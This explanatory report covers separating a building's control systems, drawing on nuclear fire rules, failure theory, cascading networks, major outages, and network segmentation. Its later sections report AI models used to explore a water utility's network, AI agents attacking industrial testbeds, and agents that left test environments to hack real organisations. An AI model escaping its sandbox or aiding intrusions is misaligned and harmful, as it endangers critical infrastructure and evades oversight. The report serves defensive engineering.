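Regulators had already issued guidance on keeping electrical systems physically independent. NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) dates it to February 1974, several years after construction of the plant began. In November 1980 the commission published binding fire rules, known as Appendix R, for plants operating before 1979. These plants must leave at least 20 feet of clear space between redundant safety cables, or protect them with fire barriers and active fire protection. They must also separate circuits like those for the indicator lights as strictly as safety circuits,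 or isolate them from the safety circuits physically and electrically.

Adding 20 feet of space to a finished plant is expensive. One observer estimated in 1976 that changes across the industry would cost $7 billion to $12 billion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that plants were still working on the changes 40 years after the fire. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, by the anti-nuclear group NIRS, describes widespread non-compliance in 1992, partly because some fire barrier materials did not meet the requirements.

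Since 2004, plants have been able to use fire modelling and risk analysis instead of the fixed rules. The first two to try this found it much more complex than expected. *Appendix R to Part 50* was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

### General Design Criterion 24

Appendix R mainly keeps a single fire from damaging all of a plant's redundant safety equipment. A separate rule, General Design Criterion 24, covers the connection between a reactor's control systems and the protection system that responds when something goes wrong. The criterion is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 50*, which sets minimum design requirements for water-cooled nuclear plants.

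Criterion 24 allows the protection and control systems to share components, but the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence if any shared component, or any part of the control system, fails. Designers must also limit the connections between the systems so that these do not significantly impair safety.

Suppose a protection system has three pressure sensors and shuts down the reactor if any two indicate high pressure. To save money, the designers let the control system use one of these sensors as well.

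1. The shared sensor sticks at a low reading.
2. The control system responds by raising the pressure, which creates the hazard.
3. The protection system now has only two working sensors, and needs both to report high pressure.
4. If either of them fails, the reactor does not shut down.

This design breaks the rules because Criterion 21 does not allow a single failure to disable the protection system, and Criterion 24 requires that to remain true after the shared sensor has failed. The designers could add a fourth sensor or give the control system its own. Criterion 24 is more specific than clause 11.2.4 of IEC 61511 because it sets out which failures engineers must assume and what must still work afterwards.

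The US rules also count several failures as one if they result from a single occurrence. A fire that burns the cables of two redundant systems therefore counts as a single failure, even if it destroys hundreds of components.

In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, which would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. The main changes listed in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) do not include Criterion 24 or cable separation.

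### Unknown causes and deliberate attacks

The introduction to the US design criteria still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant equipment among the matters that need further work. An analyst can include a common cause only after thinking of it. Before the Browns Ferry fire, the resistors in the indicator light circuits looked like adequate isolation, and an estimate of b from past equipment failures would probably not have accounted for a fire started by a candle.

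Software adds to the problem. McCrea-Steele points out that IEC 61511 and a related standard treat the failure rate of software as virtually impossible to assess. Even separate teams can write programs that contain the same mistake.

An overlooked cause of failure matters most when the estimated risk is very small. Suppose something nobody has considered, such as a burst pipe above the battery room, disables all three layers in one of every thousand overheatings. An uncontrolled fire then occurs about 0.00011 times a year instead of 0.00001, or eleven times as often. To trust the lower figure, the hospital would have to show that such a cause occurs in far fewer than one in 10,000 overheatings. It could never learn this from its own experience, because it has only one overheating every ten years.

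The calculation also assumes that failures coincide only by chance, but an attacker can make them coincide. Someone with a stolen maintenance password might silence the alarm, close the suppression valve and then turn off the cooling. The figure of 0.1 overheatings a year no longer applies, because the attacker chooses when the battery overheats, and the alarm and suppression are certain to fail. In the 2017 Triton attack, attackers broke into a safety instrumented system at a Saudi petrochemical plant.

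The 61508 Association warns that cyber risk rises as control and safety systems become more integrated. Analysts can work out which layers of protection an intruder could disable with a single password or workstation, even without an estimate of how likely an attack is. For example, if a battery cut-off had its own sensor and no network connection, an attacker with a stolen password would also have to get into the battery room to disable it.

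## How do failures spread between connected systems?

The beta-factor model covers failures in which a single cause disables several systems at once. A failure can also start in one system and spread to the next. For example, a power cut can stop the cooling, and the heat can then shut down the computers. Sociologists and engineers have studied how this happens in real accidents, and physicists have built simplified models of it.

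### Perrow's two variables

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why some systems are prone to serious accidents. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* attributes this to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part rapidly affects others, with little slack to absorb it.

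Suppose a nightly backup of the example hospital's badge records fills the shared network and delays temperature readings from the battery room. This interaction is complex because nobody thought of the backup as a threat to the batteries. The coupling is loose if the batteries take hours to overheat, since a technician then has time to find the problem, and tight if they take two minutes. A fan that stops the instant its breaker trips is also tightly coupled to the breaker, but designers can easily foresee that failure and install a second fan on another circuit.

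When a system has both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow therefore considered some accidents in such systems unavoidable. He called them "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

Perrow doubted that more safety equipment would help, because it adds parts that can interact. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

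Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's two variables, complexity and coupling, but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only redundancy as a remedy, which does add complexity, and that engineers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the airspace into sectors, limits how controllers hand over aircraft between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct a mistake. Precautions can also work when engineers have not identified every possible cause of an accident, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks for an unforeseen reason.

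Separating a building's control domains is a remedy of this kind. Perrow's theory gives no accident rates, so it does not show how much separation would help, and a plant that runs for 40 years without a major accident does not refute it.

### Simon's case for modules

The social scientist Herbert Simon had explained the advantages of modules two decades earlier in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on their behavior only in aggregate in the long run.

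His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room even out in a few hours, although the rooms may still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Someone predicting a room's temperature over those days needs only one thermometer reading from each of the other rooms.

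Near-decomposability is roughly the opposite of tight coupling. Its main safety benefit is that weak connections can delay a problem's spread from one domain to another long enough for staff to act, though they may not stop it.

Simon also told a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, whereas Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part:

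- Tempus finishes a watch in about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).
- Hora finishes a subassembly in about nine of every ten attempts (0.99¹⁰).
- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, but an interruption costs him about 5 parts' worth of work, compared with about 100 for Tempus.

Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Hora's method works because each subassembly holds together by itself. A control domain offers the same benefit only if it can keep running when its neighbours stop.

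### Hazards that nobody owns

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can happen even when every part works. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) gives the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander as examples. The components met their requirements, but the designers had misunderstood what the components would do together. Some of the errors were in how the designers had assigned functions to components.

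Leveson's account of a 1995 airliner crash near Cali, Colombia, shows how a hazard can be missed when responsibility is split between organisations. The pilot wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The chart labelled it R, so he typed R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. The supplier of the charts and database had not told airlines about differences between the two, and no single international standard covered the databases. Leveson lists seven explanations for why the pilot's request was followed by the wrong entry, from haste in the cockpit to the missing standard, and considers all of them plausible.

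Dividing a building into domains can create similar gaps. Suppose the grid fails and the hospital's generators are slow to start. The power system switches off the chillers to save battery charge, as the electrical engineer specified. But batteries give off heat while they supply current, so they warm up just as their cooling stops. The electrical engineer is responsible for the list of equipment to switch off and the facilities engineer for the cooling set points, but neither is responsible for battery temperature during a power cut.

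This is a reason to analyse the domains together, but not necessarily to control them together. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe interactions as well as broken components. The hospital could make one person responsible for hazards that cross domains without letting any single computer control all four.

### Safeguards that cause failures

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

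- **An added guard may be the threat.** If one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, a force of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a force of fifty has about a 5% chance.
- **People may take less care** if they expect a colleague to notice a problem.
- **Managers may take more risks** because they feel better protected.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that it was wrong to treat guards like redundant machine parts that don't affect each other's performance. He thought the same problem arose in almost any safety-critical job.

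Redundant equipment can also cause problems. Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft with two versions of its computerised control system. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the program that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Sagan's argument applies less directly to separation, which does not always require duplicates. But separation often requires extra equipment, such as a gateway or another backup battery, and that equipment can fail or catch fire. Placing two cables farther apart, or leaving out a cable, adds fewer new ways to fail.

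### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled this kind of mutual dependence. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2010. Their model works as follows:

1. Two networks have the same number of nodes, with random links inside each network.
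2. Each node depends on one partner in the other network, and the partner depends on it.
3. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.
4. A random share of one network's nodes fails, and their partners fail with them. This cuts other nodes off from the main clusters, so those nodes and their partners fail too. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

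Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial loss, k the average number of links per node, and P the share still working at the end. For very large networks with the simplest kind of random links, the equations reduce to:

Single network: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

Two dependent networks: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node has a link to the main cluster. The second equation squares it because the node and its partner both need that link. When P is small, squaring makes the right-hand side much smaller still, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. The working cluster therefore disappears suddenly instead of gradually shrinking to nothing.

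Solving the equations for an average of four links per node gives these results:

| Nodes lost initially | Still working, single network | Still working, dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The dependent networks collapse after losing about 39% of their nodes, whereas a single network lasts until it has lost 75%. After a 10% loss, they differ little, so a test with small faults would give almost no warning of the collapse.

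Highly connected nodes, or hubs, help a single network survive random failures. When two networks depend on each other, however, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, so hubs make the pair more fragile. In the hospital, for example, the network switch that serves every floor might get its power through one minor breaker.

### Connections that absorb load

Connections can also help. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011; published in *PNAS* in 2012) examines links that carry excess load. In its model, grains of sand fall on random nodes. When a node has as many grains as links, it topples and passes one grain along each link, which may make its neighbours topple.

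The researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links inside its own network and a probability q of a link to the other network. The researchers dropped two million grains onto them and counted the cascades that toppled more than half of one network.

Raising q from 0.001 to about 0.075 made these large cascades about 70% less frequent, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the load. Above 0.075, they became more frequent again because more cascades crossed over from the neighbour and the extra links let the system hold more sand, which fed larger cascades. The largest cascades across both networks combined grew modestly as the researchers added links.

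The best number of links also depended on which network's risk was measured. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, large cascades were rarest in the first at a q of about 0.05 and in the second at a q of about 0.3. The owners of two connected systems may therefore disagree about how closely to connect them.

The two models reach different conclusions mainly because their connections do different things. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a connection is something a node needs to work, while in Brummitt and colleagues' model it is an outlet for excess load. A chilled-water pipe between two hospital wings can be an outlet, because one wing's chillers can help cool the other on a hot day. A door controller that can't unlock without a central server depends on its connection to that server.

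The hospital can't use either model to work out how many connections are safe. Both models place links at random, but engineers choose where to run cables. The sharp threshold at 39% applies to very large networks and becomes more gradual in a network of a few hundred devices. The dependency model also leaves out backups and repairs, and its nodes stop working as soon as they lose their connection to the main cluster. But a VA fire alarm must still stop the fans when its building loses contact with the campus.

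Brummitt and colleagues also tested their sandpile model on the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, but they acknowledge that sand does not follow the laws of electric current. The model fits the different systems in a building even less well, because an overloaded door controller does not pass its work to a fan.

### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance* traces the outage to routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that links the company's data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected the data centres instead, and an auditing tool failed to block the command because of a bug.

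The failure then spread to the servers that translate Facebook's web addresses into numerical ones. When these servers lost contact with the data centres, they automatically stopped advertising their location to the internet. This makes sense when one server has a bad connection, but they all lost contact at once, so they all became unreachable even though they still worked. The internet company Cloudflare wrote in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from the data centres.

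The outage also made the repair harder. Engineers lost their normal remote access and backup route to the equipment, so they had to fix it on site. Employees couldn't use company email, and some couldn't enter their offices because their digital badges had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

Facebook lacked a management network and a door system that could work without the backbone. These would probably have made the repair faster, though they would not have stopped the faulty command. The time saved is hard to estimate, partly because the most detailed account comes from Facebook itself. The example hospital has a similar weakness, because its door controllers check badges against a central server. If the network fails, the technician sent to repair it may not be able to get in.

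### Rogers, July 2022

At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, staff at the Canadian telecoms company Rogers deleted a filter from some of its routers while tidying up their settings. Without the filter, the routers sent a flood of routing data to the core network that carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. The core began failing within two minutes, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage lasted about 26 hours, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a consultancy's report for the Canadian regulator.

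Rogers engineers normally reached the equipment through a management network, but that network relied on the core that had failed. Their phones also ran on the Rogers network, so the company had to send them SIM cards from other operators. They took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

The outage was more dangerous because the mobile masts stayed on. Many phones remained connected to them instead of switching to another company's network for emergency calls. This fits Leveson's argument, because the masts themselves had not failed.

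Rogers lacked an independent management network, which would have shortened the repair but not prevented the crash. It also ran mobile and fixed-line service on the same core. Separate cores could have kept one service running, unless staff made the same mistake in both. Rogers has since built a separate management network and decided to split the core, at an estimated capital cost of C$261 million (Rogers, 2022). The split was unfinished when Xona Partners wrote their report.

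Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw, since many operators use one to balance cost and performance. A limit on how much routing data the core routers accepted could have prevented the crash without splitting the core. Better checks might also have caught the error. Rogers had rated the whole upgrade "High" risk. Because earlier steps had gone well, its software lowered the rating for this step to "Low", which meant the change needed no laboratory test.

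### Daejeon, September 2025

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion backup batteries out of a server room. It burned for about 22 hours. Hundreds of government systems went offline, and restoring them took weeks. Many servers had not burned, but operators shut them down because they could no longer cool them. The fire also destroyed more than 850 terabytes of data that had no backup, as Jennings-Trace (2025) reported in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*.

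The missing separation was physical. If the batteries had been in a separate fire-resistant room, the fire would probably have done much less damage to the servers. Dividing the computer network into zones would not have stopped the heat. A copy of the data at another site would have saved the data but would not have prevented the outage.

The government has since finished moving the batteries out of the server rooms, according to 한정호 (2026) in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*. It also plans to build recovery systems for 97 important services by 2028, copy data continuously to a backup centre in Gongju, and close the Daejeon centre in 2030.

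The battery fire started during work to separate the batteries from the servers, so that work also needed safeguards. In December 2026, South Korea's science ministry approved mandatory safety procedures for installing, replacing and relocating major data-centre equipment, according to Telecompaper's *Korea tightens data centre safety requirements following battery fire*.

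## Do segmented networks and air gaps hold?

Separate rooms can keep a fire from spreading between systems, but they don't stop a malicious message or an intruder with a stolen password. Engineers guard against those with segmentation, which divides a network into zones and controls the traffic between them, or with an air gap, which means having no network connection at all. Both give real protection, but intruders often get around them through a connection that staff need for work or have forgotten about.

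### The Purdue model

The Purdue model sorts a site's computers into levels by how close they are to the physical equipment. Researchers at Purdue University developed it around 1990 to organise the computers in automated factories, and security engineers later used it as a plan for dividing networks. Versions differ slightly, but in the example hospital's HVAC domain the levels might look like this:

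| Level | Contents | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Battery room thermometer, chilled-water valve |
| 1 | Controllers | The controller that moves the valve |
| 2 | Local supervision | A screen in the basement plant room |
| 3 | Site-wide operations | The building management server |
| 3.5 | Buffer between plant and office | A copy of the temperature records |
| 4 | Site business network | Email and work orders |
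| 5 | Wider business network | Links to suppliers and the internet |

Each level normally exchanges data only with its neighbours. If an accountant at Level 4 opens an infected attachment, the malware can't directly contact the valve controller at Level 1.

The model separates levels but not control domains. The controllers for fire, doors, fans and breakers are all at Level 1, so a hospital could follow the model and still put them on one network. Some newer equipment also skips levels. For example, a wireless thermometer that sends its readings straight to the manufacturer's cloud service connects Level 0 to the internet.

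### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, lets engineers draw boundaries between domains as well as levels. Engineers group equipment with the same security requirements into zones, and the communication channels between zones into conduits.

The hospital might give each control domain its own zone and put the office in another. The conduit between the office and the HVAC zone could carry temperature readings out and set-point changes in, while a firewall blocks everything else. Malware in the office then can't reprogram a fan controller. But if it takes over a computer that is allowed to change set points, a simple firewall will let the change through, even if the new setting would overheat the batteries.

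Part 3-2 of the standard requires engineers to put safety equipment in a separate zone or else treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. The second option is expensive because the site then has to manage its routine equipment more strictly, the same reason Summers gave about common controllers.

The standard also has four security levels, which describe the kind of attacker a zone should withstand:

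| Security level | Protects against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, the same knowledge and high motivation |

Levels 2 and 3 differ partly in whether the attacker understands industrial equipment. The distinction becomes less useful if an AI model can supply that knowledge.

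### The demilitarised zone

A demilitarised zone (DMZ) is a small network between the office and the plant, with a firewall on each side. It corresponds to Level 3.5 in the Purdue model, and no connection should pass straight through it. In the hospital, it could work like this:

1. The building management server sends a copy of the battery temperatures to a server in the DMZ.
2. Office staff read the copy, so their computers never contact the building management server.
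3. A contractor who needs to repair the ventilation software logs in to a jump host, a closely monitored computer in the DMZ, and works on the building management server from there.

An intruder who takes over the server that holds the copy could show the office false temperatures, but would still have to get past the second firewall to change the real temperatures. The contractor's access is harder to protect, because someone who steals the login may be able to do anything the contractor can.

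### The data diode

A data diode is a gateway whose hardware carries data in only one direction. It typically has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a light receiver at the other. Nobody can use a software error or stolen password to send data back through it, because the receiving end has no transmitter. With a diode carrying data from the HVAC zone to the office, managers could read the battery temperatures, but nobody in the office could change a set point.

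This protection has drawbacks. The sender can't get confirmation that its data arrived, so it may have to send extra copies. Nobody can repair the ventilation software remotely through the diode, so a technician has to drive to the hospital at night.

The direction of the diode also matters. Military networks often use one to bring data into a secret network without letting secrets out. A diode pointing into the HVAC zone would keep the zone's records private but still let malicious commands in.

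The table compares four barriers around the HVAC zone, assuming that engineers have set them up correctly and that the contractor has remote access wherever the barrier permits it.

| Does it get through? | Firewall | DMZ | Outward data diode | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery temperatures for office staff | Yes | Yes, as a copy | Yes, as a copy | No |
| Malware from an ordinary office computer | No | No | No | No |
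| A thief with a contractor's remote login | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Malware on a technician's USB drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An air gap can make the last problem worse, because staff who can't send software updates over a network have to carry them in.

### Zero trust

Equipment may accept any command from an intruder inside its zone, because many older industrial protocols have no way to check who sent a message. Zero trust replaces trust based on network location with checks on each request. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, recommends basing these checks on identity, context and risk, and assuming that an intruder has already got in.

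Suppose a laptop in the hospital's HVAC zone sends a command at 2 a.m. to raise the battery room's set point to 35°C. A controller that accepts any command from its own zone would carry it out. Under zero trust, a gateway could first check who is using the laptop, whether the hospital issued it, whether this person may change this set point, and whether there is a work order for that night. A stolen laptop would probably fail at least one of these checks. Permissions can apply to individual data points in a controller, so a technician could be allowed to read the battery temperature but not change the set point.

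CISA and its partners say that applying office versions of zero trust to OT without adapting them is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Industrial equipment can stay in service for decades, and many old controllers can't check identities, so another device has to do it for them. Even an ordinary security scan can knock an old device offline.

Zero trust therefore supplements segmentation in OT instead of replacing it. The agencies say segmentation is often the primary line of defence, but warn that staff can bridge air gaps, misconfigure networks and write access rules that are too loose. They advise against buying equipment that relies on an air gap or segmentation alone. Zero trust is also compatible with the IEC 62443 standards. The International Society of Automation, which helps develop them, published a paper in 2024 on using them to meet zero trust aims, according to Nozomi Networks'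 *Zero Trust in OT*.

Checking every request can also create a common cause of failure. If all four of the hospital's domains shared a login server, a crash could lock staff out of all of them, and an attacker who controlled the server could get into them all. The agencies tell sites to keep office and OT login systems separate and to provide emergency access. The hospital would have to go further and consider a separate login system for each of its four domains.

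Identity checks do not stop an authorised person or AI agent from making a harmful request that their permissions allow. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate list bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of adding AI to operational technology.

### Stuxnet, Target and Triton

Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The centrifuge controllers there had no connection to the internet, and the program most likely reached them on a USB drive. It changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

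The air gap still made the attack harder, because the attackers needed someone to bring the program into the plant, knowingly or not, and couldn't rely on controlling it from outside.

The thieves who breached the US retailer Target in 2013 stole login credentials from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and HVAC contractor, and went on to reach the tills and take the details of about 40 million payment cards. Many people wrongly remember the breach as an attack through heating and cooling controls. Fazio said it used its connection to Target only for billing, contracts and project management, and did not remotely monitor or control the stores' heating, cooling or refrigeration.

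Target lacked a barrier between the systems that contractors used for paperwork and those that handled card payments, so putting its fans and chillers on their own network would not have prevented the breach. If the hospital gave its HVAC contractor an account for invoices, it would need a similar barrier between the invoicing system and the building management server.

In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders reached a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system over the network. Their software, also known as Trisis, could reprogram the safety controllers, which might have kept the controllers from responding to a dangerous fault. A physical key switch on the controllers could block such changes, but it was in the position that allowed them.

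The attack failed, apparently because of an error in the attackers' software. Some safety controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led investigators to the intrusion. The plant's network barriers had not kept the attackers out, but because the controllers were designed to fail safe, the error caused a shutdown instead of an accident.

### How many networks are well divided?

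These three cases are famous because barriers failed, so they are weak evidence of how most sites are protected. Security companies have more data, but their findings may be biased because they sell security products.

In September 2026, one of these companies, Forescout, published an analysis of 47,700 network segments. Its main finding was that only 13% of segments with at least one OT device were "fully isolated", in the narrow sense that they contained only OT devices (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). The equivalent figure for medical devices was 6% (Muncaster, 2026, *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface*).

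三村 (2026) reports in *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* that the sample covered 209 organisations and more than 2.5 million devices. 三村 cautions that the 13% figure does not mean the other 87% were undefended, because Forescout counted types of device and did not test firewalls or access rules. A segment with ten fan controllers and one office printer would fall in the 87% even if a firewall protected it well.

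The test can also pass a building whose control systems all share one segment. A segment containing the hospital's fire panel, door controllers and fan controllers would pass, because all of them are OT. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many sites separate their control domains from one another.

The camera results are more directly relevant to buildings. Of the 2,266 segments with network cameras, only 51 contained only cameras. Cameras typically shared a segment with workstations and servers, so an intruder who took over a camera might be able to reach those machines.

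Forescout advertises segmentation products on its *Network Segmentation* page, so it benefits if organisations think their networks are poorly divided. The published findings are also not broken down by region or industry, which makes it hard to judge how typical the 209 organisations are.

Some unplanned connections come from devices that people bring to work. Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* covers more than 45 million devices at 30,000 sites. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* that game consoles, streaming sticks and Teslas were on hospital and industrial networks. Tens of thousands of consumer devices is well under 1% of the devices studied, but a single one can give an intruder a way in. Claroty sells protection for these networks.

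### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several Mexican government organisations. One target was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them malicious programs that AI had written, and described the intrusion in *AI in the Breach*.

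The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January and had Claude explore it. The attacker had no earlier plan to target industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. Claude found a gateway between the office and industrial systems without anyone pointing it out, identified it as important and tried to find a way in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

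The gateway's login stopped the attacker. Segmentation had not kept the attacker from reaching it, because computers on the office network could open the login page. If the gateway had accepted connections only from a jump host in a DMZ, the attacker would have had to get past another barrier.

Dragos concluded that the models had made industrial equipment easier for the attacker to find, but had not provided new ways to attack it. This still weakens the protection industrial systems have traditionally had because few criminals understand them. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint said in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that work once too demanding to do for a single target might now take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". He added that defenders can use the same models to protect equipment so rare that security companies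 had ignored it.

### Laboratory tests of AI attackers

The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three of them produced a complete plan in about 90% of attempts. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the strongest foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the strongest American one 5.2%. The models received information about their targets and did not carry out the plans, so the test measured knowledge and reasoning more than the ability to get past real barriers.

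In October 2026, the US consultancy Booz Allen reported that AI agents had met every objective in eight test scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Starting from a compromised point at the edge of the network, agents reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes.

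These results show that agents can carry out an attack on unfamiliar equipment, at least in a laboratory. But the agents succeeded every time, so the overall score can't show which barriers work best. A more useful test for the hospital would put the same target behind a firewall, a DMZ and a data diode in turn, and have the same agents attack it while staff watch for intruders. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest. According to ExecutiveBiz, it introduced a product alongside the report that lures attacking AI agents towards decoys.

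AI companies' own barriers have also failed outside the laboratory. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left their test environments and hacked real organisations.

### Are air gaps a myth?

Security specialists have long called air gaps a myth. This can mean that few sites have a true air gap or that a true air gap gives little protection. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim.

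Sean McGurk, then a senior cybersecurity official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in 2011 that in hundreds of assessments his teams had never found a control network fully separated from the business network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. Forescout's and Claroty's findings are consistent with this, although the companies measured something different. The hospital's managers should therefore not assume an air gap exists until somebody has looked for forgotten modems, laptops and contractors' connections.

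Stuxnet is the best evidence that an air gap can be crossed, but crossing it took an unusually sophisticated program. The Target, Triton and Monterrey attacks are weaker evidence, because the attackers came in over a network. Barriers also fail less often than the public record suggests, since attacks that a firewall stops immediately rarely become news.

A data diode or a real air gap can remove a route completely. Firewalls and logins often only delay a determined intruder, and the delay helps only if it is longer than staff need to notice and respond. Suppose the hospital's night staff need 10 minutes to notice an alarm and 20 minutes to disconnect the HVAC network. They can stop an intruder who needs two days to reach the controllers, but not one who needs 16 minutes, as in Booz Allen's test. AI attackers can therefore make the same firewall less useful by getting through it faster, even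 if they don't find a new way through.

The hospital could respond by detecting intruders sooner, automating the disconnection or removing the route. An early barrier is also safer than a late one because, as Sabin notes, even a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment that is sensitive to unexpected traffic.

Disconnecting a zone is practical only if the zone can run on its own. CISA and its partners recommend designing each zone to depend as little as possible on outside networks. The hospital's door controllers depend on a central server, so staff could disconnect the door network without disabling the badge readers only if each controller stored its own list of valid badges.

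## How can one AI join systems whose wiring stays separate?

A firewall can stop the example hospital's fan controllers from sending messages to its door controllers, but it does not stop an AI agent that has a permitted connection to each. The agent can read a badge record in the security zone and then change a set point in the HVAC zone. The firewall lets both messages through because the hospital has authorised both. The two domains can now affect each other through the agent, although no message passes directly between them.

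An agent like this can weaken separation in five ways. It can become a common cause of failure, carry instructions from one domain into another, use up safety margins to meet a shared objective, remove incompatibilities that happened to keep systems apart, and lead separate operating teams to merge or lose their skills. Researchers have demonstrated the transfer of instructions between domains on real household devices. The evidence for the other four is weaker and consists mostly of calculation, theory and tests on ordinary software.

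### What companies have deployed

Most research on language models in buildings has not let them control equipment. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four of the studies reported pilots, and none reported sustained use.

The reviewers also sorted the studies by how much responsibility the model had. At the lowest level, the model gives advice and a person decides. At the highest, it issues commands that directly affect safety, such as an emergency boiler shutdown, without human oversight. No study reached that level, but in four, a model acted alone in low-risk roles, such as adjusting comfort settings.

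The review excluded preprints and vendors' products, and one person classified all the studies. The studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The review is therefore a better guide to published research than to what current AI can do or what companies sell.

Honeywell has since launched the product closest to the hospital's agent. Forge Cognition, released in October 2026, places AI agents above the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. The launch announcement said the agents could "autonomously coordinate actions across existing systems". But the company had not switched on the autonomous mode, according to its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He expected people to stay involved for probably two to three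 years, after which customers would decide when to switch to autonomous operation.

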